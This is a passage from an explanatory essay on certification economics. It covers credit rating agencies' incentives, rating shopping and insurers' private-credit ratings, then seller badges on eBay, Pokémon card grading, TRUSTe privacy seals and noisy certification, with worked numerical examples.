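Investors, however, order too many ratings. Suppose 90 of 100 projects are good and earn 10 each, the other ten lose 20 each, and it costs 2.5 to rate a project accurately. Financing every project without ratings creates 700 in value. Rating every project and financing only the good ones creates 650, because the ratings cost 250 and prevent losses of only 200. But if other investors offer every firm the average value of 7, one investor can rate all 100 projects, offer the good ones slightly more than 7, and earn almost 20 after paying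 for the ratings. Other investors are left with the bad projects unless they also buy ratings. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh therefore find that either arrangement can create more value, depending on what people believe about the projects beforehand.

Charging investors for ratings has other drawbacks. VoxEU's *Credit ratings and regulatory risk weights* notes that investors tend not to buy information about new and small firms, which makes it harder for those firms to borrow. Sangiorgi and Spatt add that an agency with paying subscribers wants market prices to reveal less, because that makes its information more valuable.

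An issuer that pays for its own ratings may be able to hide the ones it doesn't like. It can pay one fee to learn the likely rating and a second only if it wants the rating published. Suppose three honest agencies are each equally likely to rate an issuer one grade too high or one too low. If the issuer publishes only the best of the three ratings, it will appear one grade too good seven times in eight, even though no agency has inflated its rating. Sangiorgi and Spatt point out that this bias would disappear if issuers or agencies had to disclose every preliminary rating.

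Kashyap and Kovrijnykh also explain why agencies are slow to correct mistakes. An agency has the strongest incentive to make its first rating carefully if it is paid only when it never revises that rating and the rating turns out to be right. But an agency that has already made a mistake would then have no reason to work on a revision. The best compromise is to pay something for a revision, but too little to make the agency revise promptly. Covitz and Harrison found that 75% of the price change that accompanies a typical corporate bond downgrade happens before the announcement, so an unchanged rating is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

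### Markets that expose mistakes

Prices that move before a downgrade also reveal an agency's mistake. Piccolo and Shapiro (2022), in *Credit Ratings and Market Information*, study the effect of trading in credit risk, for example through credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. A speculator who thinks a rating is too high can buy a swap cheaply. The purchase pushes up the swap's price, which suggests to everyone that the rating was wrong, even if the borrower never defaults.

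In the earlier example, bad securities defaulted 10% of the time, and the agency needed 55% of its income to come from other business to stay honest. If trading exposed enough other false ratings to raise the discovery rate from 10% to 20%, the required share would fall to 10%.

Accurate ratings leave speculators with fewer mistakes to profit from, so they do less research and their trading becomes a weaker check on the agency. Piccolo and Shapiro therefore warn that tougher penalties for inaccurate ratings would lose some of their benefit, whereas measures that make trading more informative can also improve ratings. Penalties have also proved hard to impose. When the Dodd–Frank Act raised agencies' legal liability, they withdrew their ratings from asset-backed securities, the market for those securities froze, and the SEC postponed enforcement indefinitely.

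The evidence generally suggests that outside information improves ratings. Badoer and Demiroglu found that downgrades in the United States became better predictors of default after a system called TRACE began publishing corporate bond trades that had been hard to see. In India, Gopalan and colleagues found that firms without a stock market listing had higher ratings than listed firms, and that the unlisted firms' ratings were worse predictors of later defaults. Listed and unlisted firms differ in many ways, so the American result is stronger evidence.

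### What happened when competition changed

Fitch was a minor agency until it merged with a rival, IBCA, in 1997 and then made several other acquisitions. By 2007 it rated about a quarter of the bonds in a typical industry, though its share varied between industries. Becker and Milbourn used this variation in a 2011 study, which Kashyap and Kovrijnykh describe, and found that in industries where Fitch issued more ratings, ratings overall were higher and predicted defaults less well.

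Even if Fitch grew in industries where borrowers were healthier, that would not explain why ratings became less informative. Issuers were also more likely to get a Fitch rating when Moody's and S&P had rated them relatively low, which should have made the industries where Fitch grew look worse. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh think Moody's and S&P put in less effort because they had less future profit to protect. But Fitch did not expand at random, so other changes in those industries may have contributed.

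Competition does not always lower standards. Jeon and Lovo cite a study by Doherty and colleagues, which found that when S&P began rating insurance companies, it applied stricter standards than A. M. Best, the previous monopolist. A newcomer with no record in a market may need to prove itself to investors, as Mariano's model suggests.

Commercial mortgage-backed securities are claims on loans for property such as offices and shops. After S&P made a procedural mistake, issuers largely stopped hiring it for one segment of this market. Baghai and Becker, in *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, find that S&P then became more lenient than other agencies and recovered some of its lost business. Most of these securities have ratings from several agencies, so they could compare S&P's opinion of a security with other agencies' opinions of the same one.

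The simple reputation model implies that an agency in this position should become stricter to win back trust. S&P's leniency fits the double reputation described earlier, because issuers decide which agencies to hire. But rating shopping could explain part of the result. If issuers rehired S&P only for deals on which its preliminary opinion was favorable, its published ratings would look more lenient even if its standards hadn't changed. Data on the preliminary ratings that issuers rejected would help distinguish between the two explanations.

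### Ratings that only a few investors see

Ratings of privately placed debt are harder to judge. The issuer sells the debt directly to a few investors, such as insurance companies, and the agency may show the rating only to them and their regulators. Outsiders cannot compile a record of the agency's mistakes, and the debt seldom trades, so there is no market price to compare with the rating.

These ratings now matter a great deal to American life insurers. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook* that nearly half of the industry's bonds are private placements. The World Socialist Web Site, a partisan source, reports in *Insurance companies use rate shopping to boost returns from private credit* (2026) that private ratings of insurers' debt have grown tenfold since 2018.

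A rating helps determine how much capital an insurer must hold against an investment. Suppose the rules require $30 of capital for a $100 stake in a lending fund, but only $5 for $100 of highly rated notes from a company that invests in the same fund. If capital costs the insurer 10% a year, the notes save it $2.50 a year. Insurers use such a structure, called a rated note feeder. *Life insurers’ fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Moody's has warned that such structures use capital efficiently but carry untested credit risk. Moody's is not neutral, because it competes with other rating agencies, but its point about the short record does not depend on its motives.

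In most of the models above, investors want accurate ratings. But an insurer may prefer an inflated rating because it can then hold less capital, while its policyholders bear part of the risk. Making investors pay for ratings would not solve this problem, because the investor and the issuer both gain from inflated ratings.

There is some evidence that private ratings are too high. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) reports research which found that the ratings behind a growing part of the $1.8 trillion private-credit market systematically understate risk. How strong such evidence is depends on how researchers measure the true risk. If they use yields, for example, they have to allow for the extra return that investors demand on debt that is hard to sell.

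The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American state regulators set common standards, has responded with new checks on ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance, according to Rodriguez (2026) in *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*. It is also changing how insurers classify and disclose their investments, and it has begun to examine credit risk in the data centers they finance, as Lucas (2026) describes in *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure*. In September 2026 it defended its supervision of private credit in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026).

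Regulators cannot wait for defaults to show whether ratings are right. Suppose an agency's ratings imply that one in 500 securities will default each year, but the true rate is three in 500. In a sample of 500, there is a 20% chance of seeing no more than one default in a year. If the ratings were right, there would be an 8% chance of seeing three or more. One year's defaults can mislead in either direction, and because defaults tend to cluster in recessions, years with few defaults are even less informative. A better check is to have analysts with no stake in the result re-rate a random sample of the securities from the original loan documents.

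### Facts that should change your trust in a rating

| More trust | Less trust |
|---|---|
| A scandal would cost the agency most of its business | Rules or contracts would keep bringing it clients after a scandal |
| The agency earns little from this type of security | A few issuers of this type provide much of its income |
| Someone independent checked the underlying data | The agency relied on the issuer's summary |
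| The issuer had to disclose every rating it sought | The issuer could discard unfavorable opinions |
| The rating is public and the debt trades often | Few people see the rating and the debt has no market price |
| Similar securities have been through a recession | The security is of a new type, or the rating dates from a boom |
| The investor loses if the rating is too high | The investor saves capital if the rating is high |

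Agreement between two agencies is reassuring only if they worked independently. If both used the issuer's data and assumed that house prices would rise, the second rating adds little.

When the debt has a market price, an investor can compare the rating with the yield. Suppose a bond pays 3 percentage points a year more than a government bond, and investors would lose 60% of their money in a default. The extra yield would cover a default rate of about 5% a year. Investors probably expect a lower rate, because they also want compensation for bearing risk and for holding debt that is hard to sell. If other bonds with the same rating and similar trading conditions pay only 1 point extra, investors probably think this one is riskier than its rating implies.

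## Judging badges and certificates on online platforms

An online marketplace that awards badges to its best sellers is an unusual certifier. It takes a share of what those sellers earn, and it sees late deliveries, complaints and refunds that an individual buyer doesn't. It also publishes buyers' ratings near its badge, which gives buyers a second source of information about the seller.

Some features of online platforms make honesty easier. A large platform has much future business to lose, which helps a certifier stay honest in Strausz's model. Buyers notice some failures, such as late parcels, within days. A platform can also recalculate its badges every month at little cost, so sellers need not spend their gains on renewal fees.

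Other conditions for credible certification are worse on platforms. No seller has to bribe the platform, because the platform already shares in the extra sales that an undeserved badge brings. It can be lenient to thousands of sellers at once, and outsiders can't see the complaint records it relies on.

In an invented example, an undeserved badge helps a careless seller sell 100 more heaters a year at $50 each, and the platform takes a 10% commission, or $500. But 80 of those buyers would otherwise have bought a heater from another seller on the platform, so the badge brings it only $100 in extra commission. If ten disappointed buyers then leave, each taking $20 in future commissions with them, the platform loses $200 and should refuse the badge. If buyers blame the seller instead and only three leave, the platform loses $60 and still comes out $40 ahead.

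Buyers' ratings are a weaker check than they seem. *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) cites figures showing that the average eBay seller had 99.3% positive ratings and the median seller 100%. Until 2008, sellers could respond to a bad rating by giving the buyer one in return, which discouraged complaints. Sellers' profile pages showed more detailed ratings, but *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (Sifat and Alam, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of buyers looked at them.

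### When a seller's own word is enough

A seller with a good record may not need a certifier. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (Kido and Ohtsubo, 2026) studies the market for Pokémon trading cards on eBay, where a card's price depends on its condition but buyers can't inspect the card. A seller can pay Professional Sports Authenticator (PSA), an independent company, to grade the card. The seller can also describe it as "mint" for free, which Kido and Ohtsubo call self-grading, or make no claim.

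In their model, a good card is worth V and a bad one is worth nothing. A share π₀ of cards is good, so a card with no claim sells for π₀V. PSA charges a fee c and never passes a bad card. The seller's reputation, ρ, is a score from 0 to 1 based on past feedback, not a probability. A false claim always comes to light after the sale and costs the seller φρ, so a seller with a higher reputation loses more.

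If buyers believed every self-graded card was good, the owner of a bad one would get V − φρ by lying and π₀V by staying quiet. Self-grading is therefore honest as long as

V ≤ φρ/(1 − π₀).

For more valuable cards, some owners of bad cards lie and buyers pay less for a self-graded card. The chance that such a card is good settles at π₀ + φρ/V, which makes lying and staying quiet equally profitable. The owner of a good card then earns π₀V + φρ by self-grading and V − c by using PSA, so PSA is the better choice when

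V > (φρ + c)/(1 − π₀).

More than one equilibrium can exist. Kido and Ohtsubo choose between them by making the standard assumption that buyers attribute an unexpected claim to whichever owner would gain from making it under a wider range of buyers' beliefs.

Their illustrative values, converted here to dollars, are a penalty φ of $50, a fee of $20 and a 30% share of good cards:

| Seller's reputation | Self-grading is honest | Some self-grading is false | Owners of good cards use PSA |
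|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Up to $14 | $14 to $43 | Above $43 |
| 0.5 | Up to $36 | $36 to $64 | Above $64 |
| 1.0 | Up to $71 | $71 to $100 | Above $100 |

A platform can widen the first column by raising the penalty, for example by making bad feedback more visible.

### How new sellers get stuck

Kido and Ohtsubo then let reputation change over repeated sales. Each sale of a good card raises it, and each false claim lowers it by the same amount. If a seller of $50 cards can't use PSA, 100 cards lead to these results:

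| Reputation | Chance that a self-graded card is good | Good cards sold | False claims | Reputation then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 30 | 45 | Falls |
| 0.2 | 50% | 30 | 30 | Stays the same |
| 0.4 | 70% | 30 | 13 | Rises |
| 0.7 | 100% | 30 | 0 | Rises |

The balance at 0.2 is unstable. A seller who slips just below it lies more often, loses more reputation and ends up at zero, while a seller just above it climbs to the top. The general formula for this point is

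ρ* = V(1/2 − π₀)/φ,

which is positive only if good cards are in the minority.

Cheap certification removes the trap. When the fee is $20, a seller with a reputation below 0.3 sends good cards to PSA and makes no claim about bad ones. Good sales raise the seller's reputation, and no false claims lower it. At 0.3 the seller switches to self-grading, which is free, and starts making about 20 false claims per 100 cards. That is fewer than the 30 good sales, so reputation keeps rising.

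If the fee is $30, the seller switches at a reputation of only 0.1. At that reputation, false claims outnumber good sales by 45 to 30, so the seller's reputation stays at 0.1. If the fee is above $35, no one pays it, because it exceeds what certification adds to the price of a good card. The trap disappears when V > 2c, that is, when the fee is less than half the value of a good card. A platform that wants more trustworthy newcomers could therefore subsidize their first few certificates.

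The trap affects only sellers who lie when lying is profitable. Under the same equations, a seller who never lied would gain reputation with every good card sold, although buyers would at first pay little extra for the seller's word. The model also assumes that the penalty depends on current reputation, so a newcomer has almost nothing to lose. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, by contrast, a player gives up more for a reputation when there are more chances left to use it, so a newcomer who plans to sell for years might have good reason to be honest. In the card model, PSA never takes a bribe or misses a bad card, so the model doesn't cover the certifier's own honesty.

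### What nearly a million listings show

Kido and Ohtsubo collected 960,029 fixed-price listings from 60,386 sellers between June and December 2025 and matched each listing to the card's market price. Sellers made no claim in 63% of listings, graded the card themselves in 33% and used PSA in 4%.

The pattern broadly fits the model. Sellers used PSA more for valuable cards and self-grading more for cheap ones. The card value at which sellers switched to PSA was about 27% higher for each extra point on Kido and Ohtsubo's reputation score, where a point is slightly less than one standard deviation. Among self-graded cards that sold, each extra point was associated with a price about 8% higher relative to the card's market price.

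For PSA-graded cards, an extra point was associated with a price about 7% lower, although the model predicts no difference. Kido and Ohtsubo attribute this to well-known sellers accepting a smaller margin on these cards to sell more of them. These sellers' cards did sell more often, but Kido and Ohtsubo proposed the explanation after seeing the result.

The reputation score also partly measures a seller's size, because it combines the percentage of positive ratings with the number of them. A dealer who sells thousands of cheap cards may skip PSA because grading each one takes too long, not because buyers trust the dealer's word. The data don't include the true condition of self-graded cards, so they can't show whether reputable sellers described their cards more honestly.

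Kido and Ohtsubo acknowledge that the trap and the escape from it remain untested, because their data don't follow sellers over time. A good test would follow new sellers from their first listing and compare those who began with certified cards to similar sellers who didn't.

There is separate evidence that a badge can stand in for a seller's own record. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2015), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, found that eBay's badge increased demand most for sellers without an established reputation. The badge was also worth more when few sellers had it and when many sellers competed. A platform that gives its badge to nearly every seller therefore removes much of the badge's value to the newcomers who need it most.

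### What happened when eBay raised the bar

eBay used to award a "Powerseller" badge that depended heavily on sales volume. A senior director told Hui and colleagues that buyers took it as eBay's endorsement, although these sellers had little incentive to give great service. In September 2009 eBay replaced it with a "Top Rated Seller" badge, which also required very few low ratings and disputes. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to 4%.

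Suppose that, of 100 sellers, 10 offer goods worth $100, 30 offer goods worth $60 and 60 offer goods worth $20. If a badge covers the top two groups, badged goods sell for their average value of $70 and the rest for $20. If a stricter badge covers only the top group, badged goods sell for $100 and the rest for about $33. The best and worst sellers both gain, while those in the middle drop from $70 to $33 unless they improve. A stricter badge should therefore attract new sellers of the best and worst goods and discourage new sellers of middling ones.

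Hui and colleagues tested this by comparing about 400 product categories, because some lost up to half of their badged sellers under the new rules and others lost less than a tenth. They measured quality by positive ratings as a share of all sales, so a sale with no rating counted against the seller. The following figures come from their 2019 draft.

Categories where the share of badged sellers fell by 10% more had about 1.2% more entrants in the first three months, though this effect faded after six months. The average quality of entrants rose and stayed higher for at least a year. Most entrants were existing eBay sellers moving into a new category, so the results are less informative about people who had never sold online.

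The best fifth of entrants were clearly better than before. The worst were somewhat worse, as the model predicts, but that change could have been due to chance. As expected, prices rose over three months by about 5% for sellers who kept a badge and 3% for those who never had one, and fell slightly for those who lost theirs.

A rough calculation from auction bids suggests that buyers' gains from trade rose by about 2%. According to the AEA's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), which summarizes the published version, buyers gained mostly in markets with more complaints. Xiang Hui, one of the researchers, added that a ride-hailing platform might do better to lower its standard for certification, since passengers need an adequate driver more than an outstanding one.

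### Better conduct or fewer sales by bad sellers

Average quality can rise without anyone behaving better. If one seller satisfies 95% of customers and another 75%, and they sell equal amounts, 85% of customers are satisfied. If the worse seller's share of sales drops to a quarter, the figure rises to 90%.

After eBay made its seller badge harder to earn, existing sellers as a group did not clearly improve. The main exception in the first six months was sellers who lost the badge and regained it within three months. Their improvement is weak evidence of extra effort, because they had to score better to regain the badge, and some may just have had a lucky quarter. Sellers who kept the badge throughout also improved in the categories more affected by the change, but only after six months.

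In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers, which made it safer for buyers to complain, and buyers' experiences improved. Klein and others (2016) found that the improvement did not come from bad sellers leaving. Using eBay's internal data, Hui and others (2018) found that bad sellers stayed but sold much less, which accounted for 49% to 77% of the improvement. That leaves at most about half for better conduct. Buyers benefit either way, but a platform can't take a rise in average quality as proof that individual sellers have improved.

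### Targets that sellers can control

eBay later redesigned its badge again because it thought the old rules were unfair to sellers, who could lose the badge through events beyond their control, such as a courier strike. The new rules relied less on buyers' ratings and more on records of on-time shipping and unresolved claims. Sifat and Alam summarize a study of the change by Hui, Jin and Liu (2025), which found that sellers improved on the measures that counted, particularly near the cutoffs.

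The new measures may be fairer to sellers, but they have a drawback if they miss what buyers care about. In categories where the shipping and claims records closely matched buyers' own reports, buyers valued the badge more and were more likely to return to eBay within six months. The difference in return rates is useful evidence about the platform's incentives, because eBay stands to lose returning buyers if it awards badges carelessly.

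The redesign also shifted sales toward large sellers in some markets. Hui and colleagues suggest certifying individual listings instead of sellers, so that a small seller can earn trust without a long sales history. They advise platforms to watch for sellers who aim just above a cutoff and for declines in aspects of quality that the badge doesn't measure. A cluster of sellers just above the cutoff on eBay may only mean that they stop trying once they qualify, whereas a similar cluster of results just inside the pollution limit in Gujarat was a sign of false reports.

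### A trust seal that attracted the wrong sites

TRUSTe sold privacy seals for websites to display. Unlike a marketplace, it didn't handle the sites' transactions, and visitors might never find out if a site misused their data. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Benjamin Edelman used safety ratings from a service called SiteAdvisor to compare sites that had the seal with others in a list of more than 500,000 popular websites. He reports that 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

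Edelman, in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, argues that TRUSTe did too little checking, so its seal appealed most to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways. If TRUSTe had passed every applicant, untrustworthy sites would have needed to be only about 2.2 times as likely to apply as others to produce the paper's figures. TRUSTe would have had to reject 55% of untrustworthy applicants and no trustworthy ones to cancel out that difference.

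TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. But the failure rate doesn't show whether the applicants that failed were the untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe rejected about 70% of untrustworthy applicants if all the sites it rejected were untrustworthy, but about 12% if it rejected sites more or less at random.

A fairer objection is that the seal covered privacy while SiteAdvisor rated safety more broadly, so a site could keep its privacy promises and still be unsafe. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But the difference remained when Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, looked only at complex commercial sites, so the fact that the seal was more common on such sites does not fully explain it.

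The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped annual recertification more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013, while its website promised a review every year. According to PL&B's *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC* (2014), TRUSTe's chief executive replied that the skipped reviews were less than 10% of its annual reviews, and that most of the clients concerned had two-year contracts and were reviewed every other year.

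A two-year interval between reviews might have been adequate, but visitors who read the promise had no way to know that this interval applied. Clients could tell that nobody had reviewed them. TRUSTe could therefore have gained the double reputation that Frenkel describes, as lenient among clients and strict among the public. The FTC's final order (2015) bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process. An order like this makes a certifier's description of its process more believable, but it doesn't make a weak test more rigorous.

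### Why a platform might prefer a noisy badge

TRUSTe's seal was weak because of poor checking. A platform may also have a reason to keep its badge imprecise, even if it treats every seller fairly. If buyers know that two sellers' heaters are equally good, the sellers have to compete on price. If only one of them happens to get a badge, that seller can charge more.

In *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, Shapiro and Vu (2025) find that this advantage is never large enough in their model if buyers care only about average quality, because noise also makes a good certificate less informative. The result can change if buyers are loss-averse, meaning they especially dislike getting less than they expected. In one example, two-thirds of products are worth 3 and the rest are worth 1. With accurate certificates, each seller earns 0.44 on average before fees. If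 half of certificates are replaced by a random result, each seller earns 0.37 when buyers care only about average quality, but 0.46 when they are loss-averse.

Shapiro and Vu also ran an experiment with 152 students in Vietnam. In each round, two sellers learned the quality of their own product and could buy a certificate, which they were free to hide. They could make unverified claims instead. They then set prices, and two buyers chose what to buy. Some sessions had no certificates, some had accurate ones and some had certificates that were right 50% to 90% of the time and otherwise random. The averages per round were:

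| Range of quality | Certificates | Seller's revenue | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 | Accurate | 51.9 | 16.8 |
| 50 to 100 | Noisy | 52.3 | 4.5 |
| 80 to 100 | Accurate | 54.9 | 36.2 |
| 80 to 100 | Noisy | 68.4 | 15.3 |

A platform that took a fixed percentage of sales would have earned 25% more with noisy certificates than with accurate ones when products were similar, and about 1% more when they varied widely. Buyers were much worse off with noisy certificates in both cases. However, buyers in the experiment couldn't leave for another market, and the risk of losing them is the main thing that would discourage a real platform from using a noisy badge. The result for similar products also comes from only 12 people in the accurate sessions and 20 in the noisy ones.

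When quality varied widely, buyers rightly treated a missing certificate as bad news, since sellers who skipped certification had worse products on average. Buyers bought 79% of the time if certificates didn't exist, but if certificates were available and neither seller showed one, they bought only 69% of the time in the accurate sessions and 63% in the noisy ones. When all products were fairly good, at least 90% of buyers bought whether or not they saw a certificate. A platform that introduces a badge can therefore hurt good sellers who don't have it yet, especially in categories where a bad purchase is a real danger.

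Shapiro and Vu leave it to future research to model platforms that choose their badges strategically. The eBay studies measure how sellers and buyers respond to a badge, not whether eBay applies its rules honestly, so they don't fill this gap. Models such as that of Mathis and colleagues, in which a certifier becomes lax once its reputation is good enough, might apply to a platform, but neither the eBay studies nor the card data test them.

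An outsider could test a platform's honesty by ordering the same product from random samples of badged and unbadged sellers and comparing what arrives. The buyers should use ordinary accounts so that neither the sellers nor the platform can treat them specially. Repeating the test after the platform raises its commission would show whether it lowers its standards when it earns more from each sale. The outsider could also check whether sellers who buy advertising from the platform keep their badges after complaints that led other sellers to lose theirs.
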